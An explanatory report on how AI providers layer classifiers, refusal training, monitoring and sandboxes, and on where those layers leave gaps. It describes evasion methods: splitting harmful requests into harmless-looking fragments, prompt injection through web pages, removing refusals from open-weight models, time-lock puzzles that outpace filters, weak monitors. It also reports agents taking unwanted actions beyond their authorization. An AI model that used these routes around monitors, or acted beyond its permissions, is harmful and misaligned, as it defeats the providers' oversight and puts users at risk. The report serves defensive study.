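# How Adversaries Exploit Gaps in AI Monitoring and Safety Layers

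## What are the safety layers of an AI system, and who attacks them?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let the public use large language models, programs that write text and code on request and increasingly operate other software. A model's useful skills are hard to separate from its dangerous ones. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both programmers who want to fix them and intruders who want to exploit them. Providers therefore add safety layers. A safety layer is any one protection between a user's request and a harmful result, such as the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers or a rule about who gets access. Monitoring is the layer that tracks how people use the system, live or afterwards, to detect misuse and act on it. A gap is a set of harmful requests or actions that the layers together fail to stop or detect.

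Anthropic and OpenAI describe their safety layers in similar terms. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed classifiers (automated filters), access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also has four layers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists them as alignment (getting the model to behave as its developers intend), security and isolation, blocking safeguards, and monitoring with response. Anthropic's list concerns people who misuse a finished product, while OpenAI's also covers the model's own conduct from training onwards, and so includes isolation measures that ordinary chat users never encounter.

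### One request, layer by layer

A user who asks a model to look for security flaws in a piece of software may maintain that software or plan to break into it. The following safety layers apply to the request, roughly in this order.

| Layer | What it sees | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | The account and its approvals | Before the first request | Blocks |
| Input classifier | The request | Before the model answers | Blocks or diverts |
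| Refusal training | The conversation, from inside the model | While the model answers | Declines |
| Output classifier | The answer | Before the user can read it | Blocks |
| Log analysis | Stored traffic, across requests and accounts | Afterwards | Records and alerts |
| Account enforcement | The findings about an account | After an investigation | Blocks later requests |

Access control determines which models a user can reach. Anthropic's June 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share one underlying model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI has comparable programmes for vetted experts, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. This layer depends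 on what the provider can find out about the user, which may be little. When the US government imposed export controls on both Claude models on 12 June, Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

A classifier is a separate automated system that judges a request or an output and can block it. Anthropic's classifiers are smaller AI systems that run during the conversation. They sort cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as building ransomware, high-risk "dual use", low-risk "dual use", and benign work such as debugging. The request for security flaws could fall into more than one category. Anthropic considers it low-risk if other models or tools can already find the flaws, and high-risk if they can't easily do so. Anthropic also concedes that high-risk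 work can be a legitimate job or an attack, depending on who is doing it and under what authorization. A classifier can rarely tell which from the words of a request, and it has little else to go on. Anthropic is therefore blocking high-risk requests from everyone who uses Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are trustworthy.

When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so the conversation can continue. No single classifier covers every kind of harm. The cyber classifiers don't cover non-technical fraud and scams, and biology has its own classifier.

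If the request gets through, it reaches the model, which is trained to decline dangerous requests. Unlike the other layers, this refusal training is part of the model itself. That matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's internal parameters so that anyone can run a copy. No provider then controls access, analyzes logs or bans users. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, basic techniques can also cheaply remove the trained refusals, and whoever runs the copy can switch off any additional monitoring models. The developer also cannot patch weaknesses in copies that other people host.

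The output classifier checks what the model has written before the user sees it. It can catch attacks that the input filter misses, because a user can hide a harmful request in an innocent story, but the answer must contain the harmful material to be useful to them. Because the classifier judges each answer separately, it passes a harmless one even if the user is collecting many such answers to assemble something harmful.

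Only log analysis can put such pieces together, though it blocks nothing at the time. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a consultancy's commentary, describes retaining customers' data for 30 days, with the stated purpose of catching novel attacks, new ways past the safeguards, and abuse spread over many requests. OpenAI uses both AI agents and human reviewers for this work and, as 日本時事新聞 reports, sees investigators' ability to gather evidence across several accounts as an advantage. Such analysis is needed to detect adversarial distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers without authorization and uses them to train a second model that lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many benign answers about coding and defence may pick up skills that also serve attacks. Every request may look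 harmless on its own, so OpenAI investigates coordinated attempts in addition to using classifiers and model training.

The last safety layer is action against the account. A provider that identifies a malicious user can ban the account, which blocks further requests from it but doesn't undo answers already delivered.

### Further layers for agents

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running commands, editing files, opening web pages or sending messages. Text filters cover only part of what an agent does, because an action can cause harm even if no one reads its result.

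Permissions set in advance which files and networks the agent can reach. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes them for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which runs commands on the user's own machine. The surrounding software enforces limits on the file system and the network, and the user controls those limits. Permissions block a forbidden action when the agent attempts it, regardless of the text that led to it. However, they do not depend on an action's purpose, so a harmful action within the limits still goes ahead.

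Reviewing an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out can catch some of what permissions let through. OpenAI's version, Auto-Review, evaluates operations that look risky and hands them back to the user. The company generally requires employees who work with Codex to use it.

An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits the damage the agent can do. OpenAI nests three barriers for research on its most advanced models. A sandbox restricts the model's privileges, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. These barriers work without detecting whether an action is harmful, but only as long as the builders haven't overlooked a way out.

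Monitoring also works differently for agents. After a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions, OpenAI paused its internal use and rebuilt its safeguards around "trajectory-level monitoring", which covers the course of an agent's work and not only the latest step. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the system as of August 2026. Classifiers flag suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the tools used, the model's reasoning and its actions. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something of concern. An alert does not itself stop the model, but OpenAI has a separate central switch over its research workloads that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

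### Defence in depth

OpenAI and Anthropic both call their layered approach "defence in depth", meaning protection that does not depend on any single barrier. OpenAI says that when one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit its consequences or alert staff in time to intervene. Anthropic similarly says that no mechanism is perfect alone, but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers typically use complementary layers.

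An extra safety layer helps more when it fails on different requests from the layers already there. Suppose three layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same disguises fool all three, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases.

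A strong layer can also hide a weak one. SecureBio, an outside group, tested the layers of an OpenAI model separately before the model's release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Variants with the full production safeguards refused every request in that test. Testing only the complete product would have missed that the model's own refusals, one of its two defences against those requests, were nearly absent. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

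Layers that judge whether something is harmful make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that the layer flags, such as a programmer's debugging question that the cyber classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. Moving a given classifier's boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. It can also move the boundary back, as in its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which reports a revised classifier that blocks far fewer benign questions about biology. The effect of an error depends on the layer. A false positive in a live filter turns away a legitimate user, whereas one in log analysis takes up some of an investigator's time, so a provider can set the later layer to flag more cases.

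### Three adversaries

An agent with access to a company's files might send a confidential document to an outside server because the user told it to, because a stranger hid the instruction in a web page the agent read, or because the step seemed to further its task, even though nobody asked for it. The log entry could look the same in all three cases, but the layers that could have prevented it differ.

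The first adversary is a user who wants forbidden help. They can see their own requests, the answers and any notice of a block, and they can change the wording, the order of questions and the account they ask from. With a hosted model, they cannot alter the model or its classifiers, or see the provider's logs. Their usual tool is the jailbreak, a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Against a layered system, a jailbreak must get the model to comply without triggering the classifiers.

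According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks are narrow and unblock one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. When the UK AI Security Institute times how long its own experts take to find one, it also requires the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. What counts as a jailbreak also depends on what the safeguards are for. Some users coax Claude into revealing its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, but Anthropic does not count this as a cybersecurity risk because it publishes those instructions itself.

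The second adversary uses prompt injection and does not need an account. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, so that the system serves the attacker instead of its user. The attacker usually controls only that material. They generally cannot see the conversation or the user's files, and may learn that the attack worked only when something reaches them. They benefit from the user's honesty, because access control has approved the right person, that person's request is innocent, and a ban would fall on the victim. The layers that can help are those that inspect incoming material and those that limit or review the agent's actions.

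The third adversary is the agent itself when it acts beyond its authorization. Calling it an adversary does not imply malice. OpenAI describes one model as tending to take unwanted actions without permission while pursuing the user's own goal, and *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's agents have moved beyond intended boundaries despite existing controls. An agent has access to more information than either human adversary, including the task, the files, the results of each command, and often the error message that a barrier returns. It can change anything its permissions allow. Filters that check the user's request for bad intent do not catch this behaviour because the user has none. Monitors have to rely on the agent's actions and written reasoning, so OpenAI tests how reliably that reasoning reveals unsafe behaviour.

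Developers test separately for jailbreaks, prompt injection and whether the model obeys restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, has a section on each, with the third under alignment. For the later GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI wrote of risks from "malicious misuse by human actors and from unauthorized, misaligned model behavior", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

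The mix of adversaries changes over a model's life, and OpenAI changes which safety layers it relies on most. During training, the model has no customers, so the concern is the model itself, whose alignment is still uncertain, and the company relies on isolation and monitoring. When employees begin to use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the document, public release multiplies the users and settings and brings in people who intend to make the model do harm. The company then relies mainly on alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact.

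## Where do the gaps lie?

Gaps in the safety layers have six main causes: coverage, capability, aggregation, channel, access and time. Each needs its own test, so a system can pass a test for one and still have a gap from another. An attack can also combine several gaps.

### Coverage

A classifier catches the kinds of harm its developers built it to catch and usually lets others through. Anthropic trains some classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is acceptable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes such a system, whose constitution covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither this system nor Anthropic's cyber classifiers cover ordinary scams. Unless another classifier covers them, the model's refusal training is the only live layer against them.

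Broader classifiers have limits too. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) presents one with seven categories, adapted from a public standard that lists twelve hazards. The classifier leaves prompt injection and jailbreaks to separate models. This division is reasonable, but a company that installs only this classifier has no protection against either.

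A category can also be too broad. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained on machine-generated examples, with the developers' list of harms used as the instructions for generating them. Narrow subcategories make the generator produce a wider range of examples than a broad category, which yields only a few typical cases. For example, a generator asked only for "fraud" might produce many fake lottery wins and hardly any fake invoices, and the classifier would then be weak at detecting fake invoices.

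The UK AI Security Institute found uneven coverage even within a single category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak. It also suggests that misuse is easier to defend against in areas with few legitimate uses, because blocking requests there turns away fewer honest users. The differences between categories can be large. The institute's *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that, on one model, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms.

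An average score over all harms can hide such a gap, so testers need separate error rates for each category and subcategory. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has separate benchmarks for chemical misuse, biological misuse and prompt injection. Such tests still cover only the harms that somebody thought to include. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) expect benchmark results to overestimate real safety because nobody can list every harmful intent in advance.

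### Capability

A monitor designed to detect a particular harm may still miss it if the monitor is weaker than the model it guards. Providers run classifiers on large volumes of traffic and can't keep users waiting, so they often choose small, fast models. The main model may handle languages, encodings and long documents that the small one can't. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may therefore be easier to attack if its defences do not improve with it. Upgrading the main model can open this gap if the monitor stays the same.

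The clearest gaps are in language coverage. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier meant for 100 languages but trained on only 13. Its developers grouped similar languages, trained on one or two with plentiful text from each group, and relied on the similarity for the training to transfer to the rest. This takes much less work than collecting examples in every language, but performance in the other 87 depends on how well the training transfers, whereas the main model may have learned some of those languages directly from its own training text.

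A bad translation can also lead testers to report a false safety gap or miss a real one. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compares 61 model configurations in 10 languages, using 1.9 million responses. Its test requests were originally in English, and the paper cautions that they may work less reliably in translation. It recommends test sets that native speakers write from scratch.

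Small monitors may also miss harmful instructions that are scattered through a long text. According to *GuardNet* (2026), many inspect only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, whereas the main model can process a far longer document. The instructions may not stand out in any part that the monitor inspects, but the main model can still connect them.

A third difference is the time available for reasoning. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters that must accept or reject a request quickly after a shallow analysis, while the main model can reason about it at length. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents theoretical results in which filters without access to a model's internal workings face insurmountable computational barriers, even if they can rewrite a text instead of rejecting it.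 These results don't establish how often an attacker could find such a case in a real product.

Testers can expose a capability gap by giving the monitor and the main model the same harmful requests in many languages and formats, then looking for requests that the monitor passes and the main model answers well. Answer quality matters because disguising a request can make the main model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Some of what a monitor misses is therefore of limited use to an attacker. But the difference between the two attacks worried the researchers, who expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

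### Aggregation

Some harmful projects consist of requests that are each harmless on their own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Requests for a cover letter or help with an interview question are ordinary, and the fraud is apparent only when all the requests are seen together with the false identity.

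Refusal training can fail when a harmful request is split into smaller questions, just as message-by-message classifiers do. GPT-5 answered about 1% of harmful biology questions when Brown and colleagues asked them directly, but it answered 48.3% of the smaller questions they made from the same material.

They then measured how well classifiers could recognise the fragments, using the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Llama Guard 3, a small classifier from Meta, reached 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on fragments. Further training on examples of the same attacks raised its scores to 0.89 on jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on fragments. The test was hard because the harmless fragments came from questions about related subjects that models normally answer. Real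 monitors face the same difficulty whenever a legitimate researcher and an attacker work in the same field.

Monitoring improves when it takes the user's history into account. Brown and colleagues took up to 30 of the most suspicious messages from each user's history of 10 to 400 messages and had a model judge them together. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small classifier, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model. The weaker monitor gained less from the same evidence, so this gap is linked to the capability gap. Large amounts of harmless traffic still increase the method's false positives, and the method works only if the provider can tell that all the messages come from one user.

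Misuse can be easier to detect from an agent's actions than from a user's questions. Pramod and colleagues simulated 1,165 conversations, half of them harmful, in which an agent carried out a task that the user had split into parts. A monitor that read the whole conversation reached an AUC of 0.96, and one that judged each of the agent's messages alone reached 0.90. These scores are much higher than those for fragments of biology questions, probably because the agent often did something recognisably harmful, such as sending a phishing email, well before it finished the task.

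Detecting a harmful conversation is easier than knowing when to stop it. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, most of their monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones, but even the best monitor raised a timely first alarm in only about half of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the mistimed alarms were early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm can still prevent the harm, but it interrupts the user before there is much evidence against them.

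The same problem can arise within a single exchange. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, so neither could catch an exchange that was harmful only when read as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the request and answer together, which cost about 50% more to run. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, which is less than half the rate. This is consistent with the old system missing harm that appeared only in the full exchange, though two vulnerabilities are a small number on which to base a rate.

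Testers can expose an aggregation gap by having the monitor review the pieces of an attack separately and then together. If the monitor passes every piece but flags the whole, the problem is that it reviews too little at once. If it also passes the whole, the cause is coverage or capability.

### Channel

A filter on the user's messages does not inspect the files, emails, web pages and program output that an agent also reads. Prompt injection exploits this gap by placing instructions in these sources. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views web pages and clicks and types in the user's own browser. Any page it visits could contain an attacker's instructions, and the agent could carry them out.

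Extending an existing filter to these other sources may not be enough, because the filter may not cover prompt injection. Pramod and colleagues tested two ready-made safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, and neither had a category for it.

The main experiment used 2,828 simulated runs, based on a published set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In every run, a tool returned text with a planted instruction. The agent obeyed it in about two-thirds of the runs, and in the rest it ignored the instruction and finished the user's task. A monitor that read everything and judged the intent of the tasks it found scored an AUC of 0.52, close to chance. It often reacted to the planted text but could not tell attacks that worked from attacks that failed. Even at its least sensitive setting, it raised an alarm in 63% of the runs in which the agent had ignored the instruction.

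Asking a monitor to rate the agent's actions, using the same text, raised the AUC to 0.985. On the split-up tasks, the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.952. With most of the models tested, action-based monitors still wrongly flagged between 28% and 48% of the split-up runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A single model wrote all the benchmark's simulated conversations, and no attacker adapted to the monitors. The results support watching actions as well as text, but they are weak evidence of how well monitors would perform against a determined opponent.

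Prompt injection also leaves less time to react. The median window for a timely alarm was 2 messages for injections, compared with 10 for split-up tasks. A monitor that reviews the work every few minutes might not identify the problem until the agent has sent the data, so the check has to come before the action.

Attackers can also combine an AI weakness with an ordinary software flaw. OpenAI reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined conventional vulnerabilities with a hijacking of ChatGPT Agent. The attack got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. Testing only the model or only the software could have missed it.

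Testers can find channel gaps by placing the same harmless instruction in each kind of material the agent reads, then checking whether the agent acts on it and whether any layer records the attempt. In real use, the evidence of a gap is an action that the user's request does not explain.

### Access

People can often reach the same model by several routes, which may not have the same safety layers. A chat application may have an output classifier that the interface for software developers lacks. Some providers offer fine-tuning, which trains a model further on the customer's own examples. Refusal is a trained behaviour, so more training can weaken it. The UK AI Security Institute lists both fine-tuning services and interfaces without certain safeguards as sources of vulnerabilities that are difficult to mitigate. Testers can detect these differences by running identical requests through every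 route, not just the chat application, and repeating them after fine-tuning.

Open-weight models are a special case because the provider cannot control which safety checks run. Requests to a hosted model pass through the provider's computers, so users cannot avoid a classifier that runs there. Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own computer and decide what runs alongside it. The developer may supply a good classifier with the model, but anyone who wants to misuse the model can turn the classifier off.

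A copy of an open-weight model keeps its refusal training, but the holder can cheaply remove it by changing the model's parameters. A hosted model's trained refusals can have the same weakness, but the classifiers around it can still work. An open-weight model has no such second barrier against a user who controls the whole system.

If someone finds a weakness after release, the developer can publish a repaired version, and honest users may well install it, but anyone who wants to exploit the weakness can keep the old copy. The developer therefore has to make its safety decisions before release, when it knows least about how people will attack the model.

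One possible remedy is to remove certain harmful sources from the training data, which may leave little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to unlock. The institute reports early evidence that this can work while preserving benign skills, though it is unclear how precise or effective it is in practice. The institute also recognises benefits of openness, including wider independent scrutiny, so the difficulty of protecting these models is only one consideration in whether to release them.

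Open models can also weaken the protection of hosted ones. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who runs a weak, unrestricted model privately and sends a stronger hosted model only the parts of a task that look innocent. The provider then has no logs of the openly harmful work.

Before releasing weights, a developer can test the model with its refusals and filters removed, since that is the version a determined attacker will have. After release, the developer can't see traffic from other people's copies, so evidence of misuse has to come from outside sources such as independent researchers, victims or police investigations.

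### Time

A weakness remains usable from the moment somebody finds it until the provider fixes it, and the provider may know about it for only part of that time. Companies can act quickly once they are told. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws that CAISI reported within one business day. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Zenity disclosed an agent vulnerability called AgentForger to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and that OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. But both fix times are counted from the report, and the provider gets no report if an attacker finds a flaw and keeps quiet.

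Even well-meaning people who find a vulnerability may have trouble reporting it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. Few of these companies build the most advanced models, so the figures do not show how the leading developers perform. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) addresses those developers and argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

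Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute see promise in programmes that pay people to report safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. OpenAI uses automated red teaming on its Atlas browser agent to find and patch weaknesses before attackers use them.

Reports of AI flaws are harder to write and handle than ordinary software reports. A model may give a forbidden answer once and refuse the same request the next time. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports state how often the bad output appears, as well as how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. It may also be unclear who has to fix a flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2024) lists ownership of a vulnerability as an unresolved problem in applying software disclosure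 practices to AI. If many products use a flawed model, for example, the model's maker and the product makers may each expect the other to fix it.

A flaw repaired in one system can remain open in others. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke one leading system in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. To measure how long flaws stay open, a provider needs to record when each one was discovered, reported and repaired. It also needs to rerun known attacks on every version still in use. It can search its logs for earlier uses of a flaw, but only as far back as it has kept them.

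| Gap | Layer that fails | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A classifier built for other harms | High miss rates in particular categories or subcategories |
| Capability | A monitor weaker than the main model | Requests that the monitor passes and the main model answers well |
| Aggregation | Refusal training and checks on single messages | A harmful whole whose parts all pass separately |
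| Channel | Filters that inspect mainly the user's text | Agent actions that follow planted text and not the user's request |
| Access: hosted models | Layers missing or weakened on some routes | Different results for the same request on different routes |
| Access: open weights | Refusal training, and any layer that the holder can switch off | Tests with the safeguards removed before release; outside reports afterwards |
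| Time | Reporting and repair | Known attacks that still work; log entries that predate the repair |

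## Why can the gaps not simply be closed?

A provider can usually fix a gap once it knows about it, but closing every gap in advance is much harder. Nobody can check every possible prompt, many requests are as useful to defenders as to attackers, and an extra safety layer often fails on the same requests as existing layers.

### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues mathematically that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails, his term for safety layers. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

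The argument starts from a provider's policy about which prompts to block. Vassilev treats all the guardrails that enforce the policy as one "checker", which accepts a statement only if it is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. He assumes that everything an AI system does is computation, so that the result covers every type of system. In his first theorem, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. In his second, prompts must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but still far too large to test exhaustively.

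The proof builds on a result that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The version for prompts of any length has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one that is also forbidden.
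2. Take a large number n and the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and all proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
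4. This search program would be short. Apart from a part of fixed length, it only has to store n, which takes about log₂ n bits (20 bits if n is a million). If n is large enough, the program has fewer than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't show this. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can recognise a prompt as harmful without knowing that length. A filter that rejects every prompt is also a finite set of rules, and no prompt evades it. Proving that every useful filter has a gap would require an assumption about the harmless prompts that the filter must let through, and Vassilev's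 proof makes none. The theorem for finite context windows has the same problem. It assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts, but one rule can cover an enormous number of prompts.

The conclusion may still be true. Vassilev also argues, less formally, that language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules to anticipate every phrasing. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Anthropic likewise thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and points out that no software is free of vulnerabilities either.

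Even if a successful prompt always exists, the theorem does not show how hard it is to find. Someone who tries enough combinations will eventually guess any password, but a long password still works because the search takes too long. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt. He adds that updating the policy makes their task harder, since a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. In NIST's account of the work, he recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is a state in which the "cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", and only testing can establish whether a particular system has reached it.

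A separate theorem, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, does concern computing time, mainly the defender's. It applies to filters that read prompts and run much faster than the model they protect. The attacker hides harmful instructions in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that takes a minimum computing time to solve. The model has enough time to solve it and the filter does not, so the filter cannot tell these prompts from innocent ones. Producing them takes the attacker about as much computing time as producing innocent ones. However, the theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, and it uses a model built for the proof, whose behaviour may be contrived. It also does not rule out a filter as slow as the model, which a provider could run if it accepted the expense and delay.

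### Dual use and the safety margin

A filter that rejected every request would have no gaps, but it would make the product unusable. Classifiers therefore have to let legitimate work through, even when it involves the same requests as an attack.

A classifier can score each request by how harmful it looks, and the provider blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. With a high threshold, the classifier catches 90 of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the others, or 999 legitimate requests. With a lower threshold, it catches 99 harmful requests but blocks 10% of the others, or 9,990. The lower threshold stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks about 9,000 more legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is typical when harmful requests are rare.

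Anthropic chose the stricter setting by adding a safety margin, which is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Much of the margin consists of low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. The classifiers also sometimes block core defensive work, such as debugging or fixing known flaws.

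Counting false positives understates how much blocking affects security professionals. The high-risk requests that Anthropic blocks for everyone include penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and writing code that exploits a vulnerability. The classifier is designed to block these requests, so the blocks don't count as false positives, but people who do this work legitimately every day still lose the model's help. Even the prohibited category includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading security software.

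The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier gives access to requests that were probably harmless anyway. By Anthropic's own assessment, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June 2026 was minor in this sense.

Closing one gap can make a classifier flag more harmless requests. After the bypass report that led to Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fortune (2026) reports a similar trade-off in separate safeguards on work to develop advanced AI models. Anthropic agreed to make those safeguards visible to users, and a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

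When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic described the safeguards as stricter than ideal and promised to reduce false positives later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company adjusted its safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Kelly, on the software vendor Waxell's blog, quotes Anthropic as telling users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session on average. That figure includes correct interventions, so it does not show how much of the reduction came from better classification and how much from a smaller safety margin.

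Anthropic was even stricter in biology, where it blocked almost all requests when it launched Fable 5. Its tests had indicated that the model could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere. But medicine often requires the same knowledge. As Anthropic points out, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company chose a very broad classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general release by weeks or months. As a result, the classifier could divert questions about lab results, symptoms or basic biology to a less capable model.

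In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. With advice from internal and external experts, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised constitution. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company also checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no false-negative rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the revised classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one.

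Retraining a classifier can reduce both kinds of error, unlike moving its threshold. But even a very good classifier can't detect an intention that the request does not reveal. Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic does not consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company is turning to access control for life science professionals, and its Life Sciences Verification Program offers them several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

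Knowing who the users are may not settle the question either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic investigated and banned their accounts, but said it could not "assert that they intended harm".

### Correlated failure

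Another way to catch more attacks is to add a second safety layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how often two layers both miss the same attack. If the layers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the rate at which both layers would miss if they failed independently. The second adds the effect of their tendency to fail together.

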